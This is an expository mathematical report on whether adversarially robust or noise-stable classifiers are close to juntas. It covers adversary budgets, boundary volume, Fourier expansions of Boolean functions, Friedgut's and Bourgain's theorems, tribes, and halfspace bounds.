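# Why adversarially robust classifiers may depend on few input features

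## Robustness, noise and dependence on an input: the notions and the question

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It is robust to the extent that small changes to the input don't change the label. A classifier can be robust because it ignores most of its input. If the label depends on only one pixel, changes to the other pixels can't affect it. But a classifier can also be robust because it combines so many pixels that disturbing a few of them rarely changes the label, just as a few miscounted ballots rarely change the result of a national election. The question is whether a classifier that rarely changes its label when its input is disturbed is ignoring most of that input.

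The suspicion that a robust classifier must depend on few input features comes from the mathematics of Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. Kindler and Safra (2004), in *Noise-Resistant Boolean-Functions are Juntas*, concluded that if random noise changes the output of such a function rarely enough, the function is nearly the same as one that depends on only a few of its bits, and the number of those bits does not grow with the length of the string. An image classifier is also a function of many inputs, and engineers try to make its output hard to change. Whether the conclusion applies to image classifiers depends on the kind of disturbance, where the inputs come from, and what it means to "depend" on an input.

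### Adversarial examples and three kinds of adversary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that a person cannot tell apart. The network labels the first correctly but gives the second a different label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that several kinds of machine learning model, including neural networks, make such mistakes consistently and with high confidence.

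According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), the most prominent defences are forms of adversarial training. The developer looks for the perturbation within a fixed budget ε that most increases the model's loss, then trains the model on the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version to lower a network's test error on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

A claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete until we specify what the adversary may do. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates (raw input variables), each of which lies here between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

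- An ℓ0 adversary may change a limited number of coordinates by any amount. With a budget of 10, she can turn ten black pixels white and must leave the other 774 alone.
- An ℓ2 adversary may move the input a limited Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 1, she can turn one black pixel white, or shift 100 pixels by 0.1 each, or shift all 784 by about 0.036.
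- An ℓ∞ adversary may shift every coordinate, but each only by a limited amount. With a budget of 0.1, she can make every pixel lighter or darker by 0.1 and none by more.

These budgets do not convert usefully into one another. The ℓ∞ attack above moves the image a Euclidean distance of up to 2.8, almost as far as repainting ten pixels does (3.2), yet it leaves every black pixel nearly black. A classifier whose label depends on whether one particular pixel is black or white would keep its label under this attack if that pixel starts near black or white, but an ℓ0 adversary with a budget of one could change the label by repainting that pixel.

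### Boundary volume and robust error

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) presents two quantities that are easy to confuse. Here f is the classifier, x is a random input, y is its true label, and z is a perturbation within the budget.

Boundary volume = Pr[ some allowed z gives f(x + z) ≠ f(x) ]

Robust error = Pr[ some allowed z gives f(x + z) ≠ y ]

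The boundary volume is the probability that a random input lies within the allowed perturbation of an input that f classifies differently. The original definition is for the ℓ2 adversary; for the other two, only the set of allowed z changes. The boundary volume does not depend on the true label, so a classifier that answers "panda" to everything has a boundary volume of zero. If half of the pictures show something else, its robust error is one half, because robust error also counts the inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without a perturbation.

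Robust error is at most the boundary volume plus the ordinary error, as Lange and Vasilyan point out. Boundary volume is in turn at most the robust error, because if a perturbation changes the answer, either the old answer or the new one was wrong. Published robustness results can therefore be used to bound boundary volume. For example, if a classifier keeps the right answer under every allowed perturbation on 70% of inputs, its boundary volume is at most 30%.

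A third definition, also in use, compares the prediction on the perturbed input with the true label of that perturbed input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) prefer it in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, where they distinguish it from two others in the literature. One compares the perturbed prediction with the original prediction, which corresponds to boundary volume, and the other compares it with the true label of the original input, which corresponds to robust error. All three agree if the classifier is right on the original inputs and no allowed perturbation changes the true label, which is roughly true of small changes to clear photographs. Otherwise they can differ sharply. For example, a classifier that is right on every possible input has no adversarial risk under the third definition but can have a large risk under the other two, because the true label can change between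 neighbouring inputs.

Boundary volume is the quantity to use for studying dependence because, like the set of coordinates a classifier uses, it does not involve the true labels. It depends only on the classifier, the allowed perturbations and the distribution of inputs.

### The Boolean cube and the test functions

The mathematical results are cleanest on the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of n bits, where each bit is +1 or −1. A Boolean function assigns +1 or −1 to every string, so it can be seen as a two-class classifier of black-and-white images. The uniform distribution gives all 2ⁿ strings the same probability, as if each bit were set by tossing a fair coin. It is a product distribution, meaning that the bits are independent.

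Much of the vocabulary comes from elections, with the bits as votes and the function as the voting rule. Most of the definitions that follow come from O'Donnell's textbook (2021). O'Donnell concedes that assuming independent and uniform votes might seem somewhat unrealistic, but defends the assumption as a good basis for comparing rules when one knows nothing else. The assumption is false for images, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and such correlations can change the answer to this report's main question. Diochnos and colleagues similarly warn that their theorems concern uniform bits and do not cover images or voices.

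Three functions will serve as test cases throughout:

- a dictator, whose output equals one particular bit;
- majority, whose output is the sign of the sum of all bits (n being odd);
- parity, whose output is the product of all bits.

On the cube, the three adversaries reduce to one. Flipping a bit changes a coordinate by 2, so flipping k bits moves the string a Euclidean distance of 2√k, and an ℓ2 budget of 2√k allows the same changes as an ℓ0 budget of k. An ℓ∞ adversary can change nothing with a budget below 2 and can change the entire string with a budget of 2. This adversary becomes interesting only when inputs vary continuously, and results proved on the cube do not directly apply to that case.

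### Random noise against the worst perturbation

Random bit noise flips each bit independently with a small probability δ. The noise sensitivity of a function at δ is the probability that this noise changes the function's output on a random input string. A function is noise-stable when this probability is low.

A dictator has a noise sensitivity of exactly δ, since its output changes only when the noise hits the one bit that counts. For majority on a long string the value approaches arccos(1 − 2δ)/π, which for small δ is about (2/π)√δ. Parity has a noise sensitivity of ½(1 − (1 − 2δ)ⁿ), so on a long string even slight noise turns its output into a coin toss; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses it as the extreme case of a rule that random flips disrupt. (Some papers redraw a bit with probability λ where others flip it with probability δ. A redrawn fair bit keeps its old value half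 of the time, so λ = 2δ. Kindler and Safra use the redrawing convention.)

Lange and Vasilyan describe noise sensitivity as a form of boundary volume with random perturbations in place of adversarial ones. The worst perturbation can have a much larger effect than the average one. For majority on 10,001 bits, noise with δ = 0.01 flips about 100 bits but changes the outcome only about 6% of the time, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. An adversary who may also flip 100 bits will flip only bits on the winning side, so she can overturn any result with a margin below 200 bits. About 95% of random strings have a margin that small.

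Trained classifiers show a gap of the same kind. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) started from the observation that state-of-the-art classifiers of the time were vulnerable to worst-case perturbations but relatively robust to random noise. They then derived bounds for a "semi-random" regime that ranges from random noise to worst-case perturbations.

Adversarial robustness is a stronger property than robustness to noise when the adversary may flip somewhat more bits than the noise usually does. She can then reproduce nearly every pattern that the noise produces, so a function with a small boundary volume must also have low noise sensitivity. But an adversary limited to ten flips cannot imitate noise that flips a hundred bits, so robustness against her does not guarantee low noise sensitivity at that noise rate.

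### Influence and juntas

A bit is pivotal on a given input if flipping only that bit changes the output. The influence of a bit is the probability that it is pivotal on a random input. The total influence of a function is the sum of the influences of all its bits, which equals the average number of pivotal bits per input. For very small δ, noise sensitivity is approximately δ times the total influence.

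For strings of 10,001 bits, O'Donnell's formulas give these values for the test functions:

| | Dictator | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits with non-zero influence | 1 | 10,001 | 10,001 |
| Influence of each such bit | 1 | about 0.008 | 1 |
| Total influence | 1 | about 80 | 10,001 |
| Noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01 | 0.01 | about 0.064 | about 0.5 |

Majority's total influence of 80 is the average number of pivotal bits per input. About 98.4% of inputs have no pivotal bits, because the margin is more than one vote. On the remaining 1.6%, all 5,001 votes for the winner are pivotal. An adversary who can flip one bit therefore succeeds on only 1.6% of inputs against majority but on every input against a dictator, even though majority's total influence is 80 times as large.

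A function of n coordinates is a k-junta if its output depends on at most k fixed coordinates, so a k-junta ignores most of its input when k is much smaller than n. A dictator is a 1-junta, and so is a constant function, which depends on no coordinates. Majority and parity are not k-juntas for any k below n. Kindler and Safra describe a spectrum with small-k juntas at one end and functions that depend equally on all their variables at the other.

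Exact dependence is too strict a criterion, though. For example, let f return −1 on the string of all −1s and +1 on every other string. Each of the n bits is pivotal on some input, so f is not a k-junta for any k below n. But with n = 20, f differs from the constant function +1 on only about one string in a million. Closeness is a more useful notion. A function is ε-close to a junta if it agrees with some junta on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

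That fraction depends on the input distribution, as Kindler and Safra stress. If each of the 20 bits were independently −1 with probability 0.97, the all-(−1) string would occur about 54% of the time, and the constant function +1 would differ from f more than half the time, even though f is unchanged. A claim that a classifier is close to a junta is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution.

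### Coordinates, features, and reliance on one input

People often phrase the question in terms of features, which can be misleading. A feature is any quantity computed from the input, so a single feature may combine many coordinates. For example, a classifier that separates day from night by the average brightness of an image relies on one feature, but that feature depends on every pixel.

Saying that a classifier "depends on few features" is also uninformative unless we restrict what counts as a feature, because every classifier depends on a single feature, its own output. De, Mossel and Neeman (2020), in *Robust testing of low-dimensional functions*, use one such restriction. They study linear k-juntas, which are functions on continuous inputs that depend only on the input's projection onto a k-dimensional subspace. The sign of x₁ + … + xₙ is a linear 1-junta because it depends only on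 the sum, yet it uses all n coordinates. A function can therefore depend on few directions without depending on few coordinates, and the junta theorems are about coordinates.

Local reliance concerns the coordinates that matter for one given input, while global reliance concerns those that matter for at least one input. For example, suppose a function takes 1,034 bits, the first ten bits encode a number from 0 to 1,023, and the output is the bit with that number among the other 1,024. Eleven bits determine the output on any single input, but every bit matters for some input. An object detector may well behave this way, relying on a few pixels in each photograph but on different pixels from one photograph to the next.

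Pivotal bits are an imperfect measure of local reliance, because in a lopsided majority vote no single bit is pivotal even though the votes together decide the result. For models with continuous inputs, the usual measure is the input gradient, the derivative of the model's output with respect to each coordinate at one input. Researchers often draw it as an image called a saliency map. Being a junta is a global property, since the same k coordinates must determine the output for every input. A sparse saliency map for each photograph doesn't show that a model is a junta, because the coordinates that matter can differ between photographs.

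### The exact forms of the question

Suppose that inputs come from a distribution D, and that a classifier f of n coordinates gives both labels reasonably often and is robust in some stated sense. The opening question is then whether some k-junta, with k much smaller than n, agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs from D. The requirement on the labels excludes nearly constant classifiers, which are trivially robust and trivially close to juntas. The error ε must be positive because no realistic degree of robustness could force f to be exactly a junta. Changing any dictator's output on a single string makes every bit relevant but barely affects its robustness.

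What remains is to choose the kind of robustness and the distribution. For an ℓ2 adversary one case is easy to settle. Let the inputs have independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and compare a classifier that returns the sign of x₁ with one that returns the sign of x₁ + … + xₙ. The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so the two have identical boundary volumes at every ℓ2 budget, although the first uses one coordinate and the second uses all of them. ℓ2 robustness by itself cannot tell them apart. The other cases take more work:

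- On the Boolean cube with uniform bits, how low must the noise sensitivity of f be before f is close to a junta, and how large is k?
- On the same cube, does a small boundary volume against an ℓ0 adversary, who flips a few bits of her choice, push f towards a junta or away from one?
- When inputs vary continuously, does a small boundary volume against an ℓ∞ adversary, who shifts every coordinate slightly, imply that f is close to a junta?
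- Which of these answers survive when the coordinates are correlated, as the pixels of a photograph and the words of a sentence are?

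## Why very noise-stable Boolean functions are close to juntas

On the Boolean cube with uniform random bits, a function is close to a junta if its noise sensitivity is low enough. It has to be well below that of majority, which is already low. The size of the junta does not grow with the length of the string, but it can exceed the number of inputs that a real classifier has. The proofs start by writing the function as a polynomial and finding which terms noise shrinks most.

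### The Fourier expansion

Every Boolean function equals exactly one polynomial in which no variable is squared or raised to a higher power. Filmus, in slides on the subject, labels this the fundamental theorem. For majority on three bits the polynomial is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

If the votes are +1, +1 and −1, the first three terms add up to ½ and the last contributes another ½, so the result is +1, as it should be. In general,

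f(x) = Σ f̂(S) x_S

where the sum runs over all sets S of bits, x_S is the product of the bits in S (and 1 for the empty set), and the number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. The coefficient equals the average of f(x)x_S over all strings, so it measures how well the parity of the bits in S predicts the output.

For a function with values +1 and −1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat each one as the fraction of the function's weight on the corresponding set of bits. Majority on three bits has a quarter of its weight on each single bit and a quarter on the set of all three. A dictator has all of its weight on one single-bit set, and parity has all of its weight on the set of all n bits. A function's degree is the size of the largest set with non-zero weight.

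### Noise sensitivity as a sum over sets

Let y be the string that results when noise flips each bit of x with probability δ. The product xᵢyᵢ is +1 with probability 1 − δ and −1 with probability δ, so its average is 1 − 2δ. Because the noise acts on each bit independently, the average of x_S y_S is (1 − 2δ)^|S|, where |S| is the number of bits in S. For two different sets S and T the average of x_S y_T is zero, since some bit belongs to only one of them and is as often +1 as −1. Multiplying the expansions of f(x) and f(y) and averaging therefore leaves only the squared terms:

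E[f(x)f(y)] = Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)²

The product f(x)f(y) is −1 when the noise changes the output and +1 otherwise, so its average is 1 minus twice the noise sensitivity. Hence

NS_δ(f) = ½ − ½ Σ (1 − 2δ)^|S| f̂(S)²

At δ = 0.01, the factor is 0.98^|S|. A function with all its Fourier weight on single bits, such as a dictator, has a noise sensitivity of 0.01. The noise sensitivity is about 0.09 if all the weight is on sets of ten bits, and about 0.43 if it is on a set of 100 bits, as in parity on 100 bits. Majority on three bits has a noise sensitivity of about 0.015.

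*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives the limit of the sum for majority on a long string as 1 − (2/π)arccos(1 − 2δ), which agrees with the noise sensitivity of about 0.064 given earlier for δ = 0.01. Expanding this limit in powers of 1 − 2δ shows that majority has about 64% of its weight on single bits, 11% on sets of three bits and 5% on sets of five. The weight on sets of more than d bits shrinks slowly as d grows, roughly like 0.5/√d.

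Low noise sensitivity thus means little weight on large sets. Kindler and Safra make this precise by using as a cutoff the set size at which the factor (1 − 2δ)^|S| falls to one half, about 34 bits when δ = 0.01. Each unit of weight on larger sets adds at least ¼ to the noise sensitivity, so the total weight on these sets is at most four times the noise sensitivity.

The formula also determines which balanced functions (those that return +1 on exactly half of all strings) are the most stable. A balanced function has no weight on the empty set, so its noise sensitivity is at least δ, with equality only if all its weight lies on single bits. Then f = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Since f² is always 1, its cross terms aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ must vanish, so only one coefficient is non-zero. The most stable balanced functions are therefore dictators and their negations. Mossel finds this a little unnatural for voting, since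 it means that the most robust election is one decided by a single person.

### Exact theorems: every relevant bit has a minimum influence

The influence of bit i equals the total weight on sets that contain i. Summing over all bits counts each set once for each of its members, so the total influence is

I = Σ |S| f̂(S)²

A function of degree d therefore has a total influence of at most d. Nisan and Szegedy combined this with a lower bound on the influence of each bit that the function depends on to prove that a Boolean function of degree d depends on at most d·2^(d−1) bits. Half the difference between the outputs of f with bit i set to +1 and with it set to −1 is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1 in the other bits. Unless such a polynomial is zero everywhere, it is non-zero on at least a fraction 2^−(d−1) of strings. So each bit that f depends on has an influence of at least 2^−(d−1),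 and since the influences add up to at most d, there are at most d·2^(d−1) such bits. For example, a Boolean function of degree 3 depends on at most 12 bits, however long the string is.

Simon had reached a similar conclusion in 1983 from the maximum sensitivity s, the largest number of pivotal bits on any single input. If bit i is pivotal on x, then at most s − 1 other bits are pivotal on x, and at most s − 1 others on its neighbour with bit i flipped. Flipping any remaining bit changes neither output, so bit i stays pivotal. Each input on which bit i is pivotal therefore has at most 2(s − 1) neighbours on which it is not, and any nonempty set of inputs with this property makes up at least a fraction 4^−(s−1) of the cube. The influence of each relevant bit is thus at least 4^−(s−1). The influences sum to at most s, so the function depends on at most s·4^(s−1) bits.

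Huang's sensitivity theorem of 2019 links the two results by showing that the maximum sensitivity s is at least the square root of the degree, which settled a conjecture of Nisan and Szegedy. Huang assigns signs to the edges of the cube so that the resulting matrix has only the eigenvalues √n and −√n, and deduces that any set of more than half the strings contains a string with at least √n neighbours in the same set. Gotsman and Linial had already shown that this implies the conjecture. Since s is also at most the square of the degree, the functions with low degree are the same as those with low maximum sensitivity, up to a change of exponent. The square root cannot be improved, because an AND of √n ORs, each on its own √n bits, has degree n and maximum sensitivity √n.

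Both hypotheses are too strict for classifiers, because one unusual input can violate them. For example, the earlier 20-bit function that returns −1 on only one string has degree 20 and maximum sensitivity 20, although it is nearly constant. A theorem about approximate dependence should use averages over inputs instead.

### Friedgut's theorem: low total influence

The average number of pivotal bits is the total influence I. A low average no longer implies a minimum influence for every relevant bit, so the counting argument fails and a function can have many bits with tiny influences. It remains to show that dropping all of these bits changes the function on only a small fraction of inputs.

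Kahn, Kalai and Linial took the first step in 1988 by proving, in Kindler and Safra's summary, that a balanced function that treats all bits alike must have a total influence of at least about log n. Friedgut proved in 1998 that functions with total influence far below this level are close to functions of few bits. For every ε, a function with total influence I is ε-close to a junta on 2^O(I/ε) bits, where the constant hidden by the O does not depend on n. Kindler and Safra quote the bound as 9^(I/ε).

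The proof runs as follows.

1. Discard the large sets. Since the sum of |S| f̂(S)² is I, sets of more than d = I/ε bits hold a weight of at most ε.
2. Keep every bit whose influence is at least some small threshold τ. There are at most I/τ of them.
3. Show that the small sets that contain a bit below the threshold also hold a weight of at most ε.
4. For each setting of the bits kept, output the label that f returns more often. Kindler and Safra prove that this junta disagrees with f on at most half of the weight on sets that reach outside the kept bits, which here is at most 2ε, so the disagreement is at most ε.

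Step 3 is the hard one. The weight on sets containing bit i adds up to that bit's influence, and the influences of the dropped bits could in principle add up to nearly all of I. The proof needs the hypercontractive inequality, which Bonami proved in 1970 and Beckner later proved independently. The inequality applies to a function g that has been smoothed by replacing its value at each string with its average value over noisy copies of that string. This smoothing multiplies the coefficient of each set S by ρ^|S|. For ρ = 1/√3, the root mean square of the smoothed function is at most (E|g|^(4/3))^(3/4).

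Now let g be half of the difference that flipping bit i makes. It is +1 or −1 on a fraction of strings equal to the influence Infᵢ, and 0 on the rest. The inequality becomes

Σ 3^−(|S|−1) f̂(S)² ≤ Infᵢ^(3/2)

with the sum over all sets that contain i. The weight on sets of at most d bits that contain i is therefore at most 3^(d−1) Infᵢ^(3/2). For a bit with influence 0.0001, single bits and pairs hold at most 0.000003, or 3% of the influence, and the rest must lie on larger sets. In other words, a bit that is pivotal only on rare inputs has most of its effect through complicated interactions with other bits, and step 1 has already thrown most of those away.

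The sum over the dropped bits is at most 3^d √τ I. This is small if the threshold τ is about 9^−d, up to factors polynomial in I and 1/ε. With d = I/ε, the number of bits kept is then roughly 9^(I/ε). The junta's size is exponential because of the factor 3^d in the hypercontractive inequality.

### Tribes: the exponential size is sometimes necessary

The tribes function shows that the exponential is necessary. It divides the n input bits into blocks and returns +1 if all the bits in at least one block are +1. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2021) show that, with suitable blocks, each bit has an influence of order (log n)/n. This is the smallest order that the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial allows for the most influential bit of a balanced function.

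Suppose 7,100 bits are split into 710 blocks of ten, and a function returns +1 when at least one block is all +1. Each block is all +1 with probability 1/1,024, and the function returns +1 on almost exactly half of all strings. A bit is pivotal when the other nine bits in its block are all +1 and no other block is, which has probability about 0.00098. The function's total influence is therefore about 6.9, roughly a tenth of majority's on the same number of bits.

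No small junta approximates this function well. If a junta depends on at most 355 bits, at least 355 blocks contain none of these bits, and with probability 0.29 at least one of those blocks is unanimous. So, whatever values the junta's bits take, the function outputs +1 with some probability p of at least 0.29. Given those values, the junta is wrong with probability at least min(p, 1 − p), which is at least 0.41(1 − p) because p is at least 0.29. Since 1 − p averages one half, the junta is wrong on at least 20% of inputs.

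With blocks of w bits, the total influence I is about 0.69w, and balancing the function takes about 0.69·2^w blocks, or 0.69·e^I. A junta on fewer than half as many bits as there are blocks has an error of at least 20%, so the size of a junta with a smaller error must grow exponentially with I.

The factor 1/ε in Friedgut's exponent is also necessary. Consider a function that returns x₁ unless three gate bits are all +1, when it returns tribes on 7,100 further bits. Its total influence is only about 2.1, because it returns tribes on just an eighth of inputs. Yet every junta on at most 355 bits errs on more than 20% of that eighth, which is at least 2.6% of all inputs. Using more gate bits and wider tribes blocks keeps the total influence near 2, while the number of bits a junta needs grows exponentially in 1/ε.

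Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, uses total influence to measure how many features matter when estimating a monotone function of binary features from noisy data. He compares a junta to a linear model with few non-zero coefficients, and low total influence to a limit on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. His examples of functions that depend on every bit despite their limited influence are tribes and majority. The exponential dependence reappears in his error bound, which is of order K/√(log n) for total influence at most K and n observations. Halving that bound requires raising the number of observations to the fourth power.

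### From total influence to noise sensitivity

Total influence can be misleading because, although it is an average over inputs, a small set of erratic inputs can dominate it. Let f return x₁, except when seven gate bits are all +1, which happens on one input in 128. On those inputs, f returns the parity of 10,000 other bits. The total influence of f is then more than 78, so Friedgut's theorem gives no useful bound, although f agrees with the dictator x₁ on 99.6% of inputs. At δ = 0.01, the noise sensitivity of f is only about 0.014. The erratic inputs have little effect on it because changing a function's output on a small fraction of inputs changes its noise sensitivity by at most twice that fraction.

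The theorems that start from noise sensitivity use the Fourier tail, which is the Fourier weight on sets of more than d bits. *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications* (2015) describes them as a family of results showing that any Boolean function that is not essentially a junta has a large tail. In the table, c and C are constants that differ from row to row, and the sharpened version is stated in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019).

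| Theorem | Tail must be at most | f is then ε-close to a junta on |
|---|---|---|
| Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2002) | cε, for d = 1 | 1 bit |
| Bourgain (2002) | c·d^(−½−η), for any fixed η > 0 | d·10^d bits |
| Bourgain, sharpened | ε/(C·√d·(log d)^1.5) | (d/ε)^(Cd) bits |
| Kindler and Safra | cε, with c depending on d | a number of bits that depends on d but not on ε |

The theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor is the approximate form of the argument about dictators. If nearly all of the weight lies on single bits, then f is nearly equal to a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. Because f² is 1, the cross terms nearly vanish, so one coefficient must dominate. For example, if a balanced function's noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01 is 0.0105, 5% above the minimum, then at most about 5% of its weight can lie on sets of two or more bits, because weight there adds at least 1.98 times as much noise sensitivity as the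 same weight on single bits. By the theorem, the function is then close to a dictator.

Bourgain's theorem covers functions that are further from the optimum. Diakonikolas, Jaiswal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distribution of the Fourier Spectrum of Halfspaces*, state it for noise: if

NS_δ(f) ≤ (ε√δ)^(1+o(1))

then f is ε-close to a junta on 2^O(1/δ) bits, times a polynomial in 1/ε. The o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to zero, so the condition is slightly stricter than a noise sensitivity of at most ε√δ. The accuracy ε no longer appears in the exponent, as it does in Friedgut's theorem.

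Khot and Naor worked out the constants of Bourgain's proof in *Nonembeddability theorems via Fourier analysis*, and their inequality shows where both the condition and the size come from. Keep each bit for which the sets of at most d bits that contain it hold a weight of at least β. At most d/β bits qualify. The weight on small sets that reach outside the kept bits is then at most a slowly growing factor times

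√d × (the tail) + 4^d √β

The first term is small only if the tail is well below 1/√d, and the second is small only if β is below about 16^−d. This bound on β makes the number of kept bits exponential in d, which is about 1/δ.

Kindler and Safra's approach is simpler than Bourgain's but requires a smaller tail, of order just below 1/d rather than just below 1/√d. It is better when the tail is extremely small compared with d. The distance from f to some junta is then at most slightly more than the size of the tail, which is optimal up to a constant factor, and the junta does not have to grow as the tail shrinks. They also proved their theorem for biased bits, with different constants.

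Kindler, Kirshner and O'Donnell, in *Gaussian noise sensitivity and Fourier tails*, removed the extra η from the exponent in Bourgain's tail condition. They first proved that any ±1-valued function of independent Gaussian variables has a tail of at least order 1/√d times its variance. The invariance principle then lets them replace the Gaussian variables with random bits, as long as no bit has much influence on the slightly smoothed function. A Boolean function with a smaller tail must therefore have influential bits.

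All of these arguments need the output to be exactly +1 or −1. A classifier usually computes a score and then thresholds it to get a label, and the conclusion may not hold for the score. Biau's example is the average of s bits, which depends on all s bits but has total influence 1 for every s. *Polynomial bounds for decoupling, with applications* cites a 2007 theorem for functions with values anywhere between −1 and +1. That theorem needs a much smaller tail, because the smoothed majority function with ρ = ½ has a tail below 4^−d but still depends about equally on every bit. A stable score can therefore depend on the whole input, and the Boolean junta theorems apply only to the label.

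### Majority marks the threshold

Bourgain's theorem requires a noise sensitivity of slightly less than ε√δ. Majority's is about 0.64√δ when δ is small, which exceeds this bound by only a modest factor, yet majority is about as far from a junta as a balanced function can be. Diakonikolas and colleagues take this as evidence that the theorem's parameters are essentially the best possible for general functions.

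The natural way to approximate majority with a junta is to take the majority vote among a fraction q of the bits. The sum of those bits has correlation √q with the sum of all the bits, so on a long string the two votes disagree with probability arccos(√q)/π. With 1% of the bits, the junta is wrong on 47% of inputs, and with half of them it is wrong on 25%. It needs about 90% of the bits to be right on 90% of inputs.

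We can see what the square root means by comparing the noise sensitivities of several functions at two noise rates. The two-level majority is Mossel's model of an electoral college, in which each of many equal-sized states votes by majority and the candidate who wins a majority of the states is elected.

| Function | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Tribes, 7,100 bits | 0.064 | 0.0007 |
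| Majority, long string | 0.064 | 0.0064 |
| Two-level majority, long string | 0.16 | 0.051 |
| Parity of 100 bits | 0.43 | 0.0099 |

When the noise rate falls by a factor of 100, the dictator's noise sensitivity falls by the same factor, majority's by a factor of 10, and the two-level majority's by only about 3. All of these sensitivities tend to zero as the noise rate does. If "noise-stable" means only that a small amount of noise has little effect, then majority is noise-stable for any number of inputs, so stability in this sense does not imply closeness to a junta.

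For strings of a fixed length, the noise sensitivity of every function, including tribes and parity, eventually falls in proportion to δ as δ shrinks, because the noise then rarely flips more than one bit that matters. At δ = 0.0001, tribes on 7,100 bits is nine times as stable as majority. This is consistent with Bourgain's theorem, which at such a low noise rate allows a junta on vastly more than 7,100 bits.

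Majority also limits newer versions of Friedgut's theorem. These replace the average number of pivotal bits with the average of its p-th power, where p can be slightly more than ½ but not ½ itself. For majority on 10,001 bits, only 1.6% of inputs have any pivotal bits, and the average square root of the number of pivotal bits is about 1.13. This average stays about the same as the number of bits grows, yet majority is not close to a junta, so a bound on the average square root cannot force a function to be close to one.

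### Majority is Stablest, read in reverse

Majority has another special place among functions without influential bits. According to the Majority is Stablest theorem, which Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, no balanced function whose influences are all tiny can be noticeably more stable than majority. Their motives came from computer science, where the theorem helps to show that some problems are hard even to approximate, and from the theory of voting. Exactly stated, for every noise rate δ and every margin there is a number τ > 0 such that a balanced function with all influences below τ has a noise sensitivity of at least

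arccos(1 − 2δ)/π − margin

and τ does not depend on the number of bits.

The contrapositive of the theorem applies to robust functions. If a balanced function has noise sensitivity 0.044 at δ = 0.01, clearly below majority's 0.064, then some bit has influence at least τ. This conclusion is weaker than closeness to a junta, but it also needs a weaker assumption. Consider an election in which the chair casts √n votes, as many as the typical margin among the other voters. When n is large, the chair decides the outcome 68% of the time, and the noise sensitivity at δ = 0.01 is about 0.045. This election is more stable than majority and has an influential voter, as the theorem requires. But predicting the outcome from the chair's vote alone fails 16% of the time, and adding a small share of the other votes hardly helps. The noise sensitivity also falls only like √δ, so Bourgain's theorem does not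 apply for small ε.

Mossel gives a stronger version of the theorem that replaces a bit's influence with its effect on the average output. The two can differ greatly. If f is x₁ times the majority of the other bits, flipping x₁ always changes the output, but knowing only x₁ doesn't help predict it. Mossel calls a function resilient if fixing any small set of bits barely changes the average output, and the bound for functions with tiny influences also holds for resilient functions. A balanced function that is noticeably more stable than majority must therefore have a small set of bits that alone partly predict its output.

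The guaranteed influence is extremely small, though. With the hidden constant in Mossel's formula set to 1, a noise sensitivity of 0.044 at δ = 0.01 guarantees a bit whose influence is at least some bound, but that bound is below 10^−100,000. The theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial already guarantees a bit with influence of order (log n)/n in every balanced function, even one that isn't noise-stable, and this bound is far larger for any string that a computer could store.

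### Halfspaces need fewer coordinates

Tribes is an unusual function, and for simpler classes of functions the junta can be much smaller. A halfspace returns the sign of w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − θ, with fixed weights w and a threshold θ. Dictators and majority are halfspaces, and so is any linear classifier on bits. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if a halfspace has a noise sensitivity of at most order ε²√δ (the exact exponent of ε is slightly above 2), it is ε-close to a junta on

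O((1/δ²) · log(1/δ) · log(1/ε))

bits. Bourgain's 2^O(1/δ) has become a little more than 1/δ². At δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, with the hidden constants set to 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 138,000 bits instead of at least 2^100, or about 10^30.

The proof sorts the weights from largest to smallest and looks for the first weight that is small compared with the combined size of the weights from that point on. If the very first weight is already small, the weighted sum behaves like a Gaussian variable. The halfspace is then either nearly constant or about as noise-sensitive as majority, and the hypothesis rules out the second case. If no such weight appears until far down the list, the weights shrink so quickly that the largest ones determine the output on nearly every input.

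In the intermediate case, Diakonikolas and colleagues fix the leading bits in every possible way. Each choice leaves a halfspace with a shifted threshold and no dominant weight. If nearly all of these halfspaces are close to constant, f is close to a junta on the leading bits. Otherwise, enough of them resemble a majority vote to push the noise sensitivity above the permitted level. Bourgain needs roughly ε, while Diakonikolas and colleagues require ε². They attribute their requirement to this case and think it is probably stricter than necessary.

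### When the bounds are vacuous

A bound on junta size is trivial if it exceeds the number of coordinates, because every function of n bits is an n-junta. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose each value is a single bit, and the classifier has two balanced classes and a total influence of 1, the lowest possible for a balanced function. With ε = 0.05 and a hidden constant of 1, Friedgut's bound is 2^20, or 1,048,576 coordinates, seven times as many as the image has. With the base of 9 that Kindler and Safra quote, the bound is about 10^19.

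With base 2, Friedgut's bound is below 150,528 only when I/ε is less than 17.2, so at I = 1 the junta must be allowed to err on nearly 6% of inputs. With base 9, the permitted error must exceed 18%. The minimum permitted error is proportional to the total influence I, so at I = 3 with base 2 it is over 17%.

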